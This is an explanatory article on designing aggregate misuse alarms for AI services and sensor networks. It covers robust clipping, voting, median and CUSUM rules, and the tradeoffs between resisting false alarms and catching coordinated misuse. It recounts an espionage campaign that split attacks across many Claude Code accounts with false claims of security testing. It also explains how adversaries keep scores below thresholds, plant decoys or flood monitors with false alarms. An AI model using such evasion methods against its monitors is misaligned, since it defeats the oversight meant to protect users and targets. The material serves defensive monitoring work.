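# Limiting any single source's influence on aggregate safety alarms

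## Aggregate alarms, noisy sources and adversaries who spread out

An aggregate alarm combines evidence from many sources and fires when the combined evidence is strong enough, even if the evidence from any one source is too weak to act on. A health agency might use one to watch for an outbreak in scattered clinic reports, and a company might use one to look for organised misuse across the accounts of an AI service.

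Such an alarm has four parts: sources, scores, a combining rule and a threshold. A source is the unit whose contribution the designer may want to limit, such as an account, a software agent, a sensor, or a client in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. A score is a number for how suspicious one source looks in a given period. The combining rule turns all the scores into one figure, most simply by adding them up, and the alarm fires when that figure reaches the threshold. The false-alarm rate is how often the alarm fires when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a failure to fire during real misuse. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

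### Misuse in pieces

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators built a framework around Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

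Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described a network of many accounts in a written statement to Congress, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Each account used a separate instance of the model for a part of the work on different targets. The parts often seemed benign and formed a pattern of malicious behaviour only when taken together.

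Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one of several automated detectors fired first and that people then took over, within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic attributed the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. Over the next ten days, its staff mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and connected the separate pieces into one campaign. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by stitching together evidence from separate sessions, which fits this investigation better than the first detection. The case is therefore good evidence that an adversary will spread misuse over accounts and that someone has to join the pieces to see how far it reaches, but weaker evidence that an aggregate alarm would have fired sooner.

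Brown and colleagues filled part of that gap with an experiment. They built an attack of this kind and tested it against an ordinary monitor, which judges one conversation at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, the monitor caught nearly every attack whose task was split up within one conversation, but only 20 percent of those whose task was split across accounts. Their remedy is an aggregate alarm that adds up the highest scores in a group of related conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports the same operating model as in the November 2025 case in every class of actor its investigators had examined, including lone individuals.

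### A thousand accounts

To see what pooling can do, suppose that a service gives each of its 1,000 accounts a daily suspicion score, scaled so that innocent accounts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 1. Assume that the scores follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. The alarm adds up all 1,000 scores.

On an ordinary day, the high and low scores mostly cancel, and the total has a mean of 0. Its standard deviation is the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, because the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent quantities add. The service sets the threshold at four standard deviations, which is 4 × 31.62, or about 126.5. If the assumptions hold, the total exceeds this threshold by chance about once in 31,600 days, or 86 years.

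Now suppose one operator runs 100 of the accounts for a common purpose, and the misuse raises each of their scores by 1.5 on average. No single account stands out, because about 67 of the 1,000 accounts would score above 1.5 on a day with no misuse. But the total now averages 150, and the alarm fires on roughly 77 days in 100. A service that judged each account separately, and wanted the same overall false-alarm rate, would have to set the threshold for a single account at about 5.4. It would then flag at least one of the 100 accounts on only about one day in 200.

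The figures for the thousand accounts depend heavily on the assumption that the accounts are independent. Real accounts share holidays, product launches and news events, any of which can raise many scores at once. If every pair of accounts had a correlation of only 0.01, too small to notice by looking at two of them, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 31.6 to about 105. A threshold of 126.5 would then produce a false alarm about one day in nine. An operator must either measure this effect on past data and raise the threshold, or subtract the shared movement before adding up the scores.

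### Why false alarms decide so much

A false-alarm rate as low as once in 86 years seems less excessive given how many checks a large service runs. If a detector judges single conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, it will produce 10,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations. If the same traffic also includes 20 harmful conversations and the detector catches all of them, about one flag in 500 is real. A reviewer who opens a flag will therefore almost always find nothing harmful, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one conversation.

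The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the thing is that the detector looks for. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gave the example of a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Only 20 records in a million are therefore worth finding. Even a detector that catches all of them must keep its false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it catches only 70 percent at that false-alarm rate, the genuine share falls to about 58 percent. If it catches all of them but its false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2 percent. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system, not its ability to detect intrusions. The input figures were guesses, but the conclusion requires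 only that intrusions be rare.

Pooling reduces the problem, because one alarm over 1,000 accounts runs one test a day instead of 1,000, but it does not eliminate it. A large service would run many aggregate alarms, one for each region, type of misuse or cluster of similar accounts. With 10,000 groups of 1,000 accounts each and every threshold set at four standard deviations, a false alarm would occur about every three days.

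How people respond to too many alarms is fairly well known from computer security. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) cites surveys finding that a typical enterprise's intrusion detection system raises 10,000 or more alerts a day, over half of them false, and that analysts ignore alerts, switch off rules or pass the work to colleagues. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists similar habits, including blanket rules that suppress a whole class of alerts, and notes that a capable attacker can exploit the blind spots they create. Axelsson expected that if only a small share of alarms were genuine, a security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even with time to check each one.

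### Two adversaries

If false alarms can disable a monitor, an adversary may cause them deliberately. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes integrity attacks from availability attacks on detectors that learn from data. An integrity attack gets hostile activity past the detector as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless, and may force the administrator to turn it off.

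Aggregate alarms therefore face two adversaries with opposite aims. One wants to cause false alarms, either so that operators start ignoring them or so that the response falls on innocent people, as happens when a service blocks users automatically. Harming innocent people this way doesn't depend on wearing operators out. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that an attacker can exploit false positives in text safeguards to get legitimate requests refused. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, did the same with harmless-looking images, succeeding up to 84 percent of the time with full access to the safeguard model.

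The other adversary wants to avoid setting off an alarm. The espionage group of 2025 was this kind of adversary, because it needed the monitors to stay quiet until it finished its work. Such an adversary would naturally use a coalition, which is a set of sources that one adversary runs or that act together. Where accounts are easy to open, one person can open hundreds to look like many people. Security researchers call these Sybil identities. The most cautious assumption about a hostile source is that it is Byzantine, meaning that it may report anything, including whatever does the most harm. An account holder usually has less freedom, because the service computes the score and the misuse leaves some trace in it. A sensor or federated client that computes its own report can report almost anything.

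One actor can play both roles in turn. Axelsson repeats an old piece of security lore that the best time to get past an ordinary burglar alarm is during the working day, when false alarms have made the guards lax. Similarly, an adversary who can trip an aggregate alarm at will can keep doing so until the operators raise the threshold, then begin the real attack and stay below the new threshold.

### One loud account

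As it stands, a single account can trip the alarm for the thousand accounts. If one account scores 200 while the other 999 still average out near zero, the total is around 200 and the alarm fires on 99 days in 100. The cause may be innocent, such as a customer's program stuck in a loop or a bug in the scoring software. A single account can also keep the alarm from firing. The total for the operator with 100 accounts averaged 150. If the scoring method allows very low scores, one more account at −200 lowers that total to about −50, and the alarm has practically no chance of firing.

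The obvious remedy is to cap the amount one source can add to or subtract from the total, which is also called clipping. Any score beyond the cap counts as the cap. A cap of 3 in either direction leaves nearly all innocent scores unchanged. The account at 200 now counts as 3 and moves the total by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the account at −200 counts as −3. An adversary who wants to cause a false alarm on an average day needs 43 accounts at the cap, because 42 add only 126 and the threshold is just under 126.5. Even 43 accounts succeed only about half the time, because the other accounts still fluctuate. The adversary needs about 59 to succeed on 19 days in 20.

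But the same cap that protects the operator from the first adversary also helps the second avoid detection. Suppose that 30 accounts are engaged in flagrant misuse and score 10 each. Without a cap, they add 300 to the total and the alarm is almost certain to fire. The cap discards most of that evidence, so they add only 90 and the alarm fails to fire on about 88 days in 100.

Other rules discard different evidence. Trimming removes the most extreme sources before combining the rest. If the service drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest scores each day, even extreme scores from a coalition of 20 never enter the total. A quorum requires a set number of sources to each look suspicious before the alarm fires. If ten accounts must score above 3, five accounts can score far higher with little risk of triggering the alarm. An adversary who manages to hold 500 accounts at 2.9 also runs little risk, although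 their scores add up to 1,450, more than ten times the alarm threshold for a plain sum.

All of these figures also depend on the service counting sources correctly. If it has linkage, meaning evidence that several accounts belong to one actor, it can treat the 43 accounts that trip the capped alarm as one source, with a single cap. But merging the 30 flagrant accounts in the same way cuts their contribution from 90 to 3. Any limit on single sources therefore leaves some coalitions undetected, and the choice among caps, trimming and quorums determines which ones.

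## Clipping the evidence from each source

The service with a thousand accounts chose its cap of 3 by eye. A 1965 result shows how to calculate the cap instead, using two models of how scores behave and a guess at how many observations follow neither.

### How one factor ruins a product

Suppose the service wants to decide whether a group of accounts is harmless or engaged in misuse. Scores in a harmless group follow the same bell curve as before, with mean 0. In a group engaged in misuse, the whole curve moves up to a mean of 1. For each account, the service divides the probability of the observed score under misuse by its probability under normal use, which gives the likelihood ratio. If the accounts are independent, the product of these ratios is the likelihood ratio for the whole group. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result restated in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests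 for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), comparing this product with a threshold catches at least as much misuse as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. For these two bell curves, the log-likelihood ratio of a score x is x − 0.5. A typical harmless account therefore contributes −0.5 and a typical misuse account +0.5. If the service requires evidence of a million to one before it sounds the alarm, the total must reach the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8.

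The account that scored 200 contributes 199.5 by itself, a likelihood ratio of roughly 10⁸⁶. It would take 372 typical harmless accounts to bring the total back below 13.8. Yet a score of 200 is hardly evidence of misuse, because it is extremely improbable under both bell curves and the ratio only shows under which one it is less improbable. A software fault would explain the score far better, but the test doesn't include that possibility.

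### Huber's clipped test

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, wanted a test in which a few bad observations could never override the evidence of the majority. He assumed that each observation follows the model with probability 1 − ε and comes from an unknown distribution with probability ε, called the contamination. He then looked for the test with the best worst-case performance, as if an opponent chose the contaminating distribution after seeing the test.

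When the accounts are harmless, the opponent tries to cause false alarms by placing its share of observations at high scores. It does best to spread them over all the scores above some point, in the proportions that make the likelihood ratio there a constant, c″. If it put them all on one score, that score would become so common among harmless accounts that a well-designed test would discount it. When the accounts are engaged in misuse, the opponent tries to prevent an alarm by spreading its observations over low scores in the same way, which makes the ratio there a constant, c′.

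The two resulting distributions are the least favourable pair, the hardest to tell apart that the contamination allows. If p₀ and p₁ are the densities of the harmless and misuse models, the least favourable densities are:

q₀(x) = (1 − ε) p₀(x) where p₁(x)/p₀(x) < c″, and (1 − ε) p₁(x)/c″ elsewhere

q₁(x) = (1 − ε) p₁(x) where p₁(x)/p₀(x) > c′, and (1 − ε) c′ p₀(x) elsewhere

Probabilities must sum to 1, and this requirement fixes both constants. With P₀ and P₁ for probabilities under the two models, c″ solves

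(1 − ε) × { P₀[p₁/p₀ < c″] + P₁[p₁/p₀ ≥ c″] / c″ } = 1

and c′ solves

(1 − ε) × { P₁[p₁/p₀ > c′] + c′ P₀[p₁/p₀ ≤ c′] } = 1.

The ratio q₁/q₀ equals the original likelihood ratio wherever that lies between c′ and c″, and the nearer of the two constants everywhere else. The best test against this opponent is therefore the ordinary likelihood ratio test with every factor clipped to this range. No other opponent can cause more false alarms, because a contaminated observation adds at most log c″ to the total, and under q₀ every contaminated observation adds exactly that.

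Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, a review of the field, point out that the worst contamination lies in the same range as clean data, not at extreme values, and looks like data from the opposite hypothesis. They add that a defective sensor whose readings fluctuate around a slightly wrong value could produce it.

### Where the cap falls

For the two bell curves, write k for the cap on the log-likelihood ratio and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard bell curve falls below z. The equation for c″ becomes

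Φ(k + 0.5) + e⁻ᵏ Φ(0.5 − k) = 1/(1 − ε).

With 1 percent contamination, the solution is k = 1.58. As a check, Φ(2.08) is 0.981, e^(−1.58) is 0.206 and Φ(−1.08) is 0.140, so the left side is 0.981 + 0.206 × 0.140 = 1.010, which is 1/0.99. With 5 percent contamination, the cap falls to 0.95. Because the two curves mirror each other, the lower caps are −1.58 and −0.95.

| Assumed contamination | Cap on the log-likelihood ratio | Score at which the cap applies | Fewest accounts that can reach 13.8 | Misuse accounts needed for an average total of 13.8 |
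|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 1 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 2.31 | 2.81 | 6 | 29 |
| 1% | 1.58 | 2.08 | 9 | 32 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.45 | 15 | 44 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 1.12 | 23 | 62 |

The last column shows how clipping affects the number of accounts needed to raise an alarm when every account follows the misuse model and nothing is contaminated. Protecting against 1 percent contamination requires four more accounts, because few scores are high enough to be capped. Protecting against 10 percent contamination more than doubles the number needed.

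The service's original cap of 3 on the score corresponds to an upper cap of 2.5 on the log-likelihood ratio, which is right if about one harmless observation in 2,000 is contaminated. A service that expects ten bad accounts in its thousand should cap the ratio at 1.58 instead, which corresponds to a score of 2.08. An adversary trying to trip the alarm then gains nothing from a higher score. The most damaging contamination in this example is densest at a score of about 2.6, which a reviewer looking at one account would hardly notice.

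The cap shrinks as contamination rises and reaches zero at about 28 percent. At that point the two least favourable distributions are identical, and no test can guarantee better performance than guessing. Fauß and colleagues note that this limit depends on how much the two original models differ, not on the detector's design. If misuse raised scores by 2 instead of 1, the test could tolerate more contamination.

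### The lower cap

The lower cap of −1.58 limits how much evidence a decoy can cancel. The decoy account at −200 would otherwise cancel the evidence from more than 400 average misuse accounts, but with the cap it cancels the evidence from fewer than four.

Enough decoys can still offset misuse after clipping. A misuse account then contributes 0.435 on average, so 28 decoys at the lower cap offset 100 misuse accounts. The service could ignore evidence of innocence by setting the lower cap to zero, but then ordinary fluctuations among harmless accounts would no longer cancel out. A thousand harmless accounts would add about 191 to the total on an average day, and the threshold would have to rise to match.

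The two caps can differ in size. In the formulas Fauß and colleagues give for unequal contamination, the upper cap depends on the contamination among harmless observations and the lower cap on the contamination among misuse observations, apart from a small constant that shifts every contribution. If a service thinks decoys are easy to make but outsiders can seldom fake misuse, it could assume 1 percent contamination for the upper cap and 5 percent for the lower one, which would give caps of about 1.58 and −0.95.

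Negative evidence can also hide misuse that involves only some of the accounts. Huber's two hypotheses describe the whole group, so the misuse model applies to every account except the contaminated ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 accounts are engaged in misuse, the 900 harmless ones outweigh them and the unclipped total averages −400. The remedy is to change the misuse hypothesis to a mixture in which each account has a 10 percent chance of being engaged in misuse. The likelihood ratio of a score x is then 0.9 + 0.1 × e^(x − 0.5), and its logarithm cannot fall below −0.105, however low the score. The logarithm has no upper limit, so it still needs to be capped from above.

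### If the assumed contamination is wrong

Nobody knows the contamination exactly. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (May 2026), Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog examined what happens when the designer's figure for it is slightly off. They measured how many observations a test needs to keep the sum of its worst-case false-alarm and miss probabilities below one tenth.

If the designer knows only that the contamination lies in some range, the best worst-case test uses the top of the range, but this can require more data than necessary. The paper's example has three possible observations. One occurs in a share 2ε of misuse cases and never in harmless ones, while the other two differ only slightly in frequency between misuse and harmless cases. An opponent who can alter a share ε of the data can make the first observation equally common in both, by removing half of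 its occurrences from the misuse data and adding as many to the harmless data. The test must then rely on the two weak signals, and the data it needs grows like 1/ε². If the opponent can alter only a slightly smaller share, ε − ε^(1+t) for some t between 0 and ½, the first observation still provides some evidence and the data requirement grows only like 1/ε^(1+2t). Slightly overestimating the contamination can therefore multiply the data requirement by a factor that grows as a power of 1/ε.

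Underestimating the contamination is worse. In the same example, a test that assumes slightly too little contamination gives the telltale observation too much weight. Planted copies of that observation then push the average contribution of harmless data above zero, so a false alarm becomes more likely as data accumulates, and almost certain in the limit.

These results are for very small ε, and the effect is much weaker when ε is larger. If the designer assumes contamination of one in a million and the true figure is 3 percent lower, the formulas overstate the data needed by a factor of about 17. If the designer assumes 1 percent and the true figure is 0.68 percent, they overstate it by only about a quarter. Underestimates also matter less at larger ε. When the true contamination is one in a million, an underestimate of 6 percent is enough to make the test fail, but when it is 1 percent,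 the test fails only if the designer assumes less than about 0.07 percent.

The bell-curve example tolerates a larger underestimate of contamination. With the cap set for 1 percent contamination, the average contribution of a harmless group stays negative until the true contamination reaches about 22 percent. Vallinayagam and colleagues also prove that sufficiently small contamination changes the data requirement by at most a constant factor, and for these two bell curves their condition holds up to about 2.6 percent. Underestimating contamination is therefore most dangerous for a monitor that relies on a rare, telling event that an adversary can plant or hide about as often as it occurs. Overestimating is safer for such a monitor because it requires more data but doesn't break the alarm.

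How the contamination arises matters less. Vallinayagam and colleagues compared opponents who add observations, who selectively remove them (as when the logs of the most suspicious accounts go missing), and who do both. Roughly doubling the assumed share of contaminated data is enough to cover the differences among them. If the opponent can see all the data before acting, the assumed share also needs to be only slightly larger.

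### If the models are wrong

Huber's calculation requires knowing the harmless and misuse distributions, but a service may have many records of normal use and few confirmed cases of misuse. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, show that treating the recorded samples as the distributions fails when scores are continuous, because hardly any value appears in both sets of records. The likelihood ratio is then infinite at each recorded misuse score and zero at each recorded harmless one, so Huber's formulas no longer give a meaningful test. They instead consider every distribution reachable by moving the samples' probability a limited distance, so a new score close to several old ones still counts as evidence.

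Clipping also gives no protection when every source is slightly off. Fauß and colleagues note that the contamination model can be too pessimistic, because it allows for outliers that could never occur, and too optimistic, because it requires all the remaining data to fit the assumed distribution exactly. Suppose a product launch raises every harmless score by 0.6. No single score looks unusual, but the average contribution is now positive, and in a large enough group the total will cross any threshold. Fauß and colleagues recommend handling such errors by specifying a band within which each true density must lie. The resulting test may dampen strong evidence without cutting it off at a fixed cap.

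### Watching continuously

An alarm usually checks its total repeatedly, which makes it more likely that the total will cross the threshold by chance. Huber described a version of his test for data that arrive one observation at a time, but he did not explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen false-alarm rate. Quang later proved in *Robust Sequential Testing* that the least favourable pair gives nearly the best worst-case waiting time when contamination is small and the two hypotheses are close.

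Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, supplied that step. Let r(X) be the clipped likelihood ratio of an observation X, and let E₀[r] be its average under the harmless model. The monitor starts with R₀ = 1 and updates it after each observation:

Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ × r(Xₙ) / ( E₀[r] + (c″ − c′) ε )

The denominator is at least as large as any average that r can have on harmless data with contamination ε. On harmless data, R therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler whose bets are fair at best. By Ville's inequality, such a gambler, starting with 1, has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The service can therefore check R at any time and sound the alarm when it reaches 1/α. If α is one in a million, the logarithm of R must still reach 13.8, but the one-in-a-million limit on the probability of a false alarm now covers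 the entire life of the monitor. This limit holds even if an adversary chooses each new contamination based on all earlier data.

The guarantee requires few extra observations in the running example. The denominator subtracts 0.0075 from the logarithm at each observation with 1 percent contamination, and 0.026 with 5 percent. The smallest number of observations that can trigger the alarm is still 9 with 1 percent contamination and 15 with 5 percent. The average number of misuse observations needed rises from 32 to 33 with 1 percent and from 44 to 48 with 5 percent.

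But the cap applies to each observation, and one source may supply many. An account that scores above 2.08 every day adds nearly 1.58 to the total each time, so it could trigger a million-to-one alarm in nine days if the other observations stayed neutral. Such an account also violates the assumption behind the guarantee, because nearly all its observations are contaminated. A service that wants to limit each source's influence must also cap each account's running total, or count each account only once.

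Long quiet periods also delay the detection of later misuse. Each harmless observation lowers the logarithm of the total by about 0.44, so after 100 of them the logarithm is near −44, and misuse must make up that deficit before it can trigger an alarm. Saha and Ramdas suggest using their process as a building block for methods that look for a change at an unknown time.

A test built for the worst case can also be slow to detect misuse that is easier to recognise than the designer assumed. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) addresses this for observations that fall into a fixed number of categories. Its monitor estimates the misuse distribution from past data and recalculates both clipping points before each new observation. As the permitted false-alarm probability shrinks, the monitor's average detection time approaches that of the best test designed with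 the misuse distribution known in advance.

Clipping also works in sensor networks with no central monitor. *Robust Sequential Detection in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Leonard and Zoubir, 2018) describes a method in which each sensor uses clipped log-likelihood ratios and repeatedly averages its running total with those of its neighbours. The least favourable pair is no longer provably optimal in this setting, but it still limits how much an outlier can contribute. Decisions take longer on average, though Leonard and Zoubir consider the increase minimal.

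### From one source to several

The same clipped sum appears in research on differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A randomised test has privacy level γ if replacing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^γ. This also limits how much one person can affect the chance of an alarm. Canonne and colleagues showed that, up to constant factors, the test that needs the least data to distinguish two known distributions at a given privacy level is a log-likelihood ratio test that clips each person's contribution and makes a slightly random decision.

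In one version of the test, the odds of an alarm equal e raised to half the clipped total. If each account's score is clipped to between −1.58 and 1.58, replacing one account's score changes the total by at most 3.16 and multiplies the odds by at most e^1.58, or about 4.9.

Work on private tests also shows how to choose the caps from data. Chen, Pasupathy and Awan (2026), in *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses*, note that the fixed clipping range used by Canonne and colleagues wastes part of the sample. Their method uses a binary search to find the range that holds the bulk of the data. At each step it counts the observations below a midpoint, adds random noise to the count and keeps one half of the range. After the search, it clips the data to the final range and adds noise to the average. With enough data, the test is as efficient as the best test without privacy,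 and their simulations show comparable power even in moderately small samples.

Both the clipping and the privacy guarantee protect against one source at a time. If replacing one source can move the total by at most c, replacing k sources can move it by as much as kc. Similarly, a test with privacy level γ for one person has level kγ for a group of k, a rule privacy researchers call group privacy. Vallinayagam and colleagues use this rule to show that a private test withstands a number of corrupted observations proportional to 1/γ. In the randomised test above, two accounts can multiply the odds of an alarm by about 24, and nine accounts by about 1.5 million.

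## Requiring several sources to agree

A designer can guard against several hostile sources at once by ignoring how extreme each score is and using only how many sources look suspicious, or how each score ranks among the others.

### Votes

A quorum of k among n sources is also called a k-out-of-n vote. If the sources are independent and each looks suspicious with probability p, the probability of an alarm is the binomial sum

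P(alarm) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j sources from n. For two out of three this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³.

Suppose each of three sensors independently gives a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days and misses 10 percent of real events. Requiring at least two of them to agree reduces false alarms to 0.03 percent of quiet days and misses to 2.8 percent of real events. If any one sensor could raise the alarm, misses would drop to 0.1 percent but false alarms would rise to 3 percent. If all three had to agree, false alarms would almost vanish but misses would rise to 27 percent.

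If one of the three sensors is Byzantine and always votes for an alarm, a mistake by either honest sensor causes a false alarm, which happens on 2 percent of days. If it never votes for an alarm, both honest sensors must notice the event, and the miss rate is 19 percent. Each error rate is about twice that of a single honest sensor, but the Byzantine sensor cannot decide the outcome alone.

The formula also assumes that the sensors raise false alarms independently. If a power fault makes all three report an event on one day in 1,000, the vote's false-alarm rate is at least 0.1 percent, more than three times the figure above.

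### The median, trimming and the breakdown point

The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted. A trimmed mean is the average of the scores left after dropping an equal number of the highest and lowest. Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad sources that can push the result arbitrarily far. A single bad source can do this to an ordinary mean. If a service drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest of 1,000 scores, it takes 21 bad sources, or about 2 percent, while for the median it takes half.

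However, an adversary only has to push the result past the alarm's threshold, which can take far fewer sources. The table compares several rules on the thousand accounts, with thresholds set so that chance causes a false alarm at most about once in 31,600 days. It uses two cases from earlier: the operator whose 100 accounts each score 1.5 higher on average, and the 30 flagrant accounts that score 10 each.

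| Rule | Alarms per 100 days, 100 accounts raised by 1.5 | Alarms per 100 days, 30 accounts scoring 10 | Hostile accounts that can cause a false alarm about half the time or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 77 | 100 | 1 |
| Sum with scores capped at 3 | 74 | 12 | 43 |
| Sum without the 20 highest and 20 lowest | 69 | 80 | 21 |
| Median | 15 | Fewer than 1 | 112 |
| At least 10 accounts above 3 | 27 | 100 | 9 |
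| At least 101 accounts above 1.5 | 86 | 23 | 36 |

The median is the hardest to trip, but 112 accounts are enough, far fewer than the 500 its breakdown point suggests. It is nearly useless here because a score of 10 moves it no more than a score of 1 would. The trimmed sum detects the 30 flagrant accounts on most days, but it would detect 20 on fewer than one day in 100.

The vote with a bar of 1.5 catches the operator with 100 accounts more often than the plain sum does. Nine tenths of the accounts are harmless, and all their fluctuations add noise to the plain sum. The vote ignores most of that noise because how far a harmless account falls below the bar doesn't affect the result.

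### Why M witnesses look like M liars

An alarm that requires ten accounts above 3 always catches the 30 flagrant accounts, but nine hostile accounts can usually trigger it. Every combining rule has to trade off catching flagrant accounts against resisting hostile ones.

An alarm that no M sources can trigger while all the others report normal data will also miss any real event that only M sources can see. During such an event, those M sources report it truthfully and the others report normal data. M liars could send exactly the same reports on a day with no event, and because the alarm must stay quiet then, it also stays quiet during the real event.

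The argument also applies to probabilities. If M lying sources can never raise the chance of an alarm above α, an event that only M sources see cannot either, because the lying sources could draw their reports from the distribution that the event would produce. This holds whether the rule is a vote, a median or a trained classifier.

The argument assumes that dishonest sources can fake any report a real event would cause, and that no other evidence is available about which sources are dishonest. If the designer knows that some sensors are tamper-proof, the rule can accept an event that only those sensors detect. Account holders have less freedom to fake, but they can still send requests that raise their scores.

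Liars can also hide an event by reporting normal data. If there are only M honest sources and all of them see the event, the reports again look like M liars raising a false alarm. The honest sources must therefore outnumber the liars. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives a similar limit for sensor networks, where detection with enough sensors can remain reliable unless more than half are Byzantine.

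### CUSUM

The votes above use one day's scores. Misuse that lasts for weeks leaves more evidence, but the monitor doesn't know when it will start. The standard method for this problem is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

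Here ℓₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of the observation at time t, and the alarm fires when W reaches a threshold h. For the two bell curves, ℓ is again the score minus 0.5. An account that starts at zero and scores 0.1, −0.7, 1.8, 0.9 and 2.1 on successive days has totals of 0, 0, 1.3, 1.7 and 3.3. Resetting negative totals to zero keeps quiet days from building up a deficit.

Researchers judge such a monitor by its mean time to a false alarm, written γ, and by its worst-case mean detection delay. γ grows roughly like eʰ. After a change, the total climbs by I per observation on average, where I is the mean log-likelihood ratio of the new data, so the delay is about h/I, or roughly (ln γ)/I. In the example I is 0.5, so a monitor for one account with a false alarm every 31,600 days on average takes about 21 days to detect misuse. Doubling the time between false alarms adds only 1.4 days. *Online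 change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Moustakides with the 1986 proof that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for a given mean time to a false alarm.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses CUSUM to track the unpredictability of successive words and flag prompts that end in text optimised to defeat a language model's safeguards.

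### One compromised sensor

When several honest sensors all register the change, the best method is to add up their log-likelihood ratios and run one CUSUM on the sum. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, showed that this fails if one compromised sensor reports a steadily rising signal whether or not anything has happened. The pooled total then climbs even without a change, and the time to a false alarm grows in proportion to the alarm threshold h instead of exponentially. To keep false alarms rare, the operator must set h much higher, which lengthens the detection delay. Their formulas imply that the worst-case delay is more than a third of the mean time to a false alarm, so a system tuned to one false alarm in ten years could take over three years to detect a real change.

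Their remedy, the second alarm, has each sensor run its own CUSUM and send a single bit when its total reaches the threshold. The fusion centre, which combines the reports, ignores the first sensor to report and raises the alarm when a second one does. An attacker's best way to cause a false alarm is to report at once, but one honest sensor must still report by mistake before the alarm is raised. To delay detection, the attacker's best strategy is to stay silent, which means two honest sensors must notice the change. In both cases the delay again grows only with the logarithm of γ.

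Waiting for two separate sensors wastes most of the pooled evidence, so Bayraktar and Lai also proposed dividing the sensors into three equal groups. Each group runs one CUSUM on its combined data, and the alarm fires when two groups have reported. With only two groups, the attacker could block detection by silencing one group if both had to report, or trigger the alarm through one group if either report were enough.

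They tested both schemes with nine sensors, one of them compromised, and compared the delays with those of a CUSUM given the identities of the eight honest sensors. When false alarms are rare, the second alarm could in theory take up to 16 times as long as this CUSUM, and the grouped version up to 5.3 times as long. The simulated delays were below both limits. Grouping requires more communication, because the fusion centre needs every sensor's data rather than one bit from each.

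### Three rules for several compromised sensors

Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, extended the problem to K sensors, of which up to M may be compromised. They also allowed for honest sensors that don't see the change. Write B for the number of honest sensors that do. Every sensor has its own CUSUM total, and they studied three ways to combine the totals:

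- The L-th alarm fires once L sensors have reached the threshold, even if they did so at different times.
- The simultaneous vote fires when L totals are above the threshold at the same moment.
- The low sum fires when the L smallest totals add up to the threshold.

For the L-th alarm and the vote, L must be at least M + 1, or the compromised sensors could raise the alarm alone. It must also be at most B, or the rule would have to wait for a false alarm from a sensor that sees nothing. For the low sum, L must be at least K + 1 − B, and at most K − M so that the rule can discard every compromised total. Each of these ranges contains a usable value only if B is greater than M, so every rule needs more witnesses than compromised sensors.

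Increasing L barely improves the L-th alarm, because every honest sensor eventually crosses the threshold by chance and the rule counts old crossings. The time to a false alarm still grows only like eʰ, and the delay stays near (ln γ)/I for every permitted L. Fellouris and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest value, M + 1.

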